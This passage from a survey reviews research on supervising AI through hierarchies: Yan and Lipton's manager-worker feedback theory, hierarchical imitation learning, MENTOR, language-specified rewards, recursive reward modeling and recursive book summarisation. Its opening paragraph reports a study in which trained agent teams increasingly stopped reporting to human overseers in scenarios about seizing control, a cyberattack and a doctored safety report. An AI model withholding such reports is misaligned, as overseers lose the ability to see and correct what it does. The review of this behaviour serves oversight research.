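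After training, a full team scored 39.0% on a set of hard mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent, but teams did not help on coding benchmarks. Much of the team's advantage came from producing more text. A single agent allowed to produce as much text achieved about four-fifths of the average gain, but took roughly three times as long.

A human who supervises such a team from the top depends partly on what its members choose to report. Zarov and colleagues tested this in three invented scenarios, with 30 runs of each at every training stage they examined. The agents almost always refused to take part in harmful acts. In a scenario about taking control from humans, every run early in training included a report to an independent inspector, but from the middle of training onward, at most 7% of runs included a report or a petition to the human committee in charge. In a scenario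 about a cyberattack, the share of runs with a report to humans fell from 77% to zero. In the third, about a doctored safety report, reporting fell and then largely recovered.

Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. They also did not train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of compute, so it is unclear whether the shared reward contributed to the decline.

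## Attempts to supervise AI through a hierarchy

FeUdal Networks and its successors learned from reward that a computer supplied. Few researchers have put human judgment into such a hierarchy. The most direct attempt, by Yan and Lipton, is theoretical and explicitly treats hierarchical reinforcement learning as a method of scalable oversight. They worry that an AI's output may be too long for anyone to score reliably, whereas Amodei and colleagues worried that people could not give enough scores.

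### Judging a long task in short pieces

In Yan and Lipton's model, a manager makes Hh decisions and a worker takes Hl steps to carry out each one, so the whole task takes Hh × Hl steps. A person can reliably judge a sequence of decisions or steps no longer than the larger of Hh and Hl, but not the whole task.

The paper's example is an AI that writes an argumentative essay with 10 arguments of 200 words each. The manager decides which argument comes next and the worker writes it out, so Hh is 10 and Hl is 200. A person can judge one 200-word passage or an outline of the 10 arguments instead of rating all 2,000 words at once.

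Every order comes with a goal, which is the state the worker should reach. If the order is to add an argument about cost, the goal is the essay so far with that argument included. At each step, the worker earns:

reward = r + κ × (1 if this is the last step and the worker has reached the goal, otherwise 0)

Here r is the human's rating, between 0 and 1 per step, so a perfect passage earns 200 points. The bonus for reaching the goal is κ = max(2 × Hh × Hl, C), where C is a constant large enough that the worker's best policy always reaches the goal. In the essay example, κ is at least 4,000.

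The bonus has to be this large because a worker that ends up in the wrong place can spoil everything that follows. An elegant passage that omits the argument about cost might earn nearly 200 points but leave the later arguments with nothing to build on. The worker's ratings don't include that later loss, so the bonus has to account for it. With a bonus of 4,000, even a 5% chance of missing the goal loses the worker 200 points on average, as much as a perfect passage can earn from ratings.

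The large bonus also makes the manager's job easier, because the manager can plan as if its workers always reach their goals instead of estimating where half-trained workers will end up.

This scheme relaxes reward hiding, because the human's rating also counts toward the worker's reward. The human can therefore give the worker a low rating for using harmful methods, such as throwing away a phone while clearing a desk.

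### When people can give numerical ratings

Yan and Lipton's first main result is that low-level feedback is enough if people can rate each piece with a number. Their algorithm adds up the ratings of a passage's pieces and uses the total as the manager's reward for requesting that passage, so nobody has to rate the outline.

They measure learning by regret, the gap between what the best hierarchy would have earned and what the learner did earn, added up over K training episodes. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the total is at most of the order of:

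Σ over tasks of (the worker's regret on that task + Hh × Hl × √n)

Here n is the number of times the manager has set the task. The workers' errors add up across tasks rather than multiplying. If the workers use a standard learning algorithm, total regret over K episodes grows roughly as √K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√K, and training on four times as many essays halves it.

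In Yan and Lipton's algorithm, the human judges the workers instead of the top-level agent, the reverse of the 2016 scheme. If training took 1,000 essays, the 2016 scheme would need 1,000 human scores, while Yan and Lipton's algorithm would need ratings for 10,000 passages. Each passage is at most 200 words, which makes each judgment manageable, but someone still has to read every word of the essays.

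### When people can only compare

If people give comparisons instead of numbers, low-level feedback may not be enough. A rater might prefer one version of the cost argument to another, and one version of a fairness argument to another, but neither preference shows whether the essay should argue about cost or fairness. Yan and Lipton prove that for any deterministic method of training the manager from low-level comparisons, there is a task on which some regret remains no matter how many comparisons people make.

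People may therefore have to compare plans as well, such as two outlines. But the value of an outline depends on how well the worker will write it up, so the rater could answer either of two questions:

- **Current execution:** How good would the essay be if today's workers wrote it?
- **Ideal execution:** How good would it be if they wrote every argument perfectly?

The first question requires the rater to know what the workers can do and to update that knowledge as they improve, perhaps with help from another AI. The second is easier, but the answers can mislead the manager. For example, a rater may choose an outline with a subtle argument that the current worker would handle badly.

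The two questions lead to different learning rates. In this table, Nl is the number of low-level comparisons and Nh the number of high-level ones:

| Feedback | Error shrinks at least as fast as |
|---|---|
| Low-level only, where that is enough | Nl^(−1/2) |
| Both levels, current execution | Nl^(−1/2) + Nh^(−1/2) |
| Both levels, ideal execution | Nl^(−1/4) + Nh^(−1/2) |

Reducing the low-level term to a tenth of its size takes 100 times as many low-level comparisons under current execution and 10,000 times as many under ideal execution. When low-level comparisons already cover every feature that distinguishes one plan from another, they are enough on their own, and Yan and Lipton advise against collecting high-level feedback.

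### What the proofs assume

The designer has to supply the goals, and the worker must be able to learn to reach each one with certainty. Yan and Lipton's guarantee compares the learner with the best hierarchy that uses the same goals, so a bad set of goals still produces a bad essay. If the designer offers several sets, an extension of the method learns to do about as well as the best one. Yan and Lipton point out that people often know good goals already, because they write essays from outlines and build programs out of helper functions. I find it harder to see who would supply goals for a task that nobody has done before.

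The proofs also assume that people judge short passages reliably, but 200 words of mathematics can be harder to check than 2,000 words of narrative. Even in an essay, the ninth argument may contradict the second. A rater can account for this when judging the ninth passage only if they remember the second, so the relevant text is much longer than 200 words.

Yan and Lipton offer proofs without a trial on human raters, and little published work appears to have followed up their theory.

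### Human judgment at the top

Most of the practical experiments put the human closer to where the 2016 proposal did. Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learns from an expert's corrections. After each attempt, the expert does the following:

1. Check whether the agent completed the whole task. If it did, no more feedback is necessary.
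2. If it failed, name the right subtask at each point where the agent had to choose one.
3. Go through the agent's subtasks in order, for as long as it chose correctly, and check whether it completed each one.
4. At the first one it failed to complete, show the correct actions for that subtask only.

Le and colleagues count one unit of effort for each label and one for each check. If a task takes 10,000 actions, split into 100 subtasks of 100 actions each, correcting a failed attempt action by action requires 10,000 units. The hierarchical procedure requires at most 300: 100 for naming subtasks, 100 for checking them and 100 for labeling the actions in one subtask. In tests on mazes with 16 rooms, the hierarchical learner approached a 100% success rate in fewer than 1,000 episodes, with a fraction of the low-level labels that a flat learner used.

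In a second version, the expert names only the subtasks, and the workers learn by trial and error from synthetic reward, such as a point for leaving a room through the right door. This is close to the 2016 proposal, except that the human tells the manager the right order instead of scoring the result. Le and colleagues tested it on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, which they divided into four subgoals. The agent mastered the first three quickly, while a similar hierarchy without the expert largely failed to learn even the second. The expert has to understand the sequence of subgoals but need not be able to play the game.

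In the maze tests, the version that trained the workers with synthetic reward needed more high-level labels than the one with an expert at both levels. Its workers learned slowly and the agent kept failing the whole task, which triggered more requests to the expert. These figures count labels, not human time, and in Montezuma's Revenge a program can supply the labels once a person has written down the sequence.

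*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a natural extension in which people compare the outcomes of subtasks instead of naming the right one. It cites a 2018 example by Pinsler and co-authors.

*MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used comparisons to train the manager of a simulated robot. A reward model learns which subgoals people prefer, and the manager learns to set subgoals that the model scores highly. The worker earns reward for reaching them, while a second copy explores with a novelty bonus and shares its experience with the first.

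Zhou and colleagues expected people to favour subgoals close to the final goal, even if the worker could not reach them yet. Yan and Lipton found the same problem with judging a plan as if the workers were perfect. MENTOR therefore limits how far away a subgoal can be and relaxes the limit as the worker improves.

In one test, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of comparisons and counted the episodes that the agent needed to succeed every time:

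| Comparisons | Approximate total | Average episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,522 |
| 10 every 100 episodes | 180 | 1,820 |
| 10 every 25 episodes | 630 | 1,565 |
| 50 every 25 episodes | 2,800 | 1,406 |

The first 180 comparisons roughly halved the training time, and the next 2,600 or so saved only about 400 more episodes. A little feedback at the top produced most of the speedup, as the 2016 argument would predict.

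However, a script made these comparisons, mostly by measuring which subgoal was closer to the final goal. When people labelled two of the tasks instead, their labels differed from the script's 10% to 20% of the time. The agent learned about as fast from the human labels, but Zhou and colleagues report only one training run per task with them. A flat agent trained on preferences rarely learned these tasks. That favours the hierarchy, but MENTOR also had the novelty bonus and other aids, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having a manager. The worker also received an exact signal from the simulator when it reached a subgoal.

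*Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes DIPPER, a system that trains its manager on comparisons without human raters. A program decides which of two attempts is better by counting how often each came close to the final goal. DIPPER did up to 40% better than rival methods on simulated robot tasks. This is evidence that comparisons can steady a manager's training while its worker is still changing, but it is little evidence of how much human feedback the manager would need.

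### Human instructions for both levels

A person can also state in advance what each level should do. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn written instructions into two reward functions, one for the manager's choice of subtasks and one for how the worker carries them out. In a simulated rescue mission, the high-level instruction was to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and the low-level instruction was to avoid hazardous zones while carrying supplies.

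The comparison system also had a manager and a worker, but the language model wrote a single reward function for both, based only on the current state and action. Such a function cannot express the rule about supplies, because it has no record of what the agent delivered last.

Thirty people watched videos of the trained agents, half of them for the rescue mission and half for a kitchen task, and rated how well the agents followed the instructions on a scale from 1 to 5:

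| Instruction | Separate rewards | Single reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: finish one type of supply first | 4.76 | 2.42 |
| Rescue: overall | 4.64 | 3.46 |
| Kitchen: chop ingredients in a given order | 4.47 | 1.70 |

Ratings for avoiding hazardous zones were similar, since a single reward function can account for whether the agent is carrying something. The raters saw only agents that had completed their task, and their ratings were not used in training. The study therefore supports giving each level its own instructions, which takes very little human time, but people still have to think of the right instructions beforehand. The simulator also supplied the ordinary rewards for finishing the task and its subtasks.

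Another option is to let people inspect the goals the manager sets. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) presents Director, an agent with a network that can turn the manager's goals into images. Director's developers suggest that a person could use these images to investigate failures, or sometimes to step in, but they did not build Director to address safety.

### Splitting up the evaluation or the task

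Two related approaches also break large judgments into smaller ones, but have no manager that gives orders. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes recursive reward modeling, in which people train simple agents first and then use them to help evaluate more capable ones. To judge an AI that writes research papers, for example, a person could use a second AI to review whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the results are new. Only the evaluation is divided, since the first AI still writes the whole paper.

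The proposal works only if evaluating the work is easier than doing it. The list of things to check must also be complete, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect of the work that nobody checks. The 2018 paper leaves open whether mistakes in the simpler agents would cause larger ones in the agents they help train. Yan and Lipton's additive bound is reassuring on this point, but it applies only to their own model.

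OpenAI's book-summarising experiment is a less reassuring case. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries until one was left. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries written by the model. They judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the hierarchy, so they did not have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same kind of feedback on whole books would cost more than 50 times as much per example.

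"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its model on 40 popular books from 2020, which paid raters read in full. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some human summaries, but on average the model did significantly worse than people. Feedback on summaries of a book's opening sections, and on one summary combining them, was enough to train a model that could summarize whole books. Adding feedback on higher-level summaries brought no improvement.

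Ratings for whole books were clearly lower than for any single step, because errors at the lower levels compounded on the way up. For example, a character in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only a short passage and reported a marriage proposal. Yan and Lipton's result avoids this problem by assuming that workers can learn to reach their goals exactly, so the next level always has a sound starting point, which a summary containing a false proposal does not provide. Summaries can also lose information that is spread across the book, such as a resentment that builds through details too small for any chapter summary to mention.

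Wu and colleagues used a fixed rule to divide the books, and suggest that a learned one might help with some of these problems. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes training an AI to divide tasks. According to the project page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, reinforcement learning would reward this AI when the answer combined from the subtasks is correct, while keeping every subtask within the abilities of a weaker model that people can supervise. This resembles a feudal manager that learns to set only tasks whose results a human could judge.

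Mai and colleagues' plan relies on part-to-complete generalisation, the hypothesis that if the solution to every subtask is aligned with human values, the complete solution will be too. The hypothesis could fail if harmless-looking steps add up to a harmful plan. They offer a roadmap rather than results, and call for researchers to measure how well the hypothesis holds.

Some tasks may not divide into subtasks. For those, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) splits the supervision among experts in different fields. Each expert only has to rule out wrong answers within their own field, and none of them needs to be able to confirm the right one.
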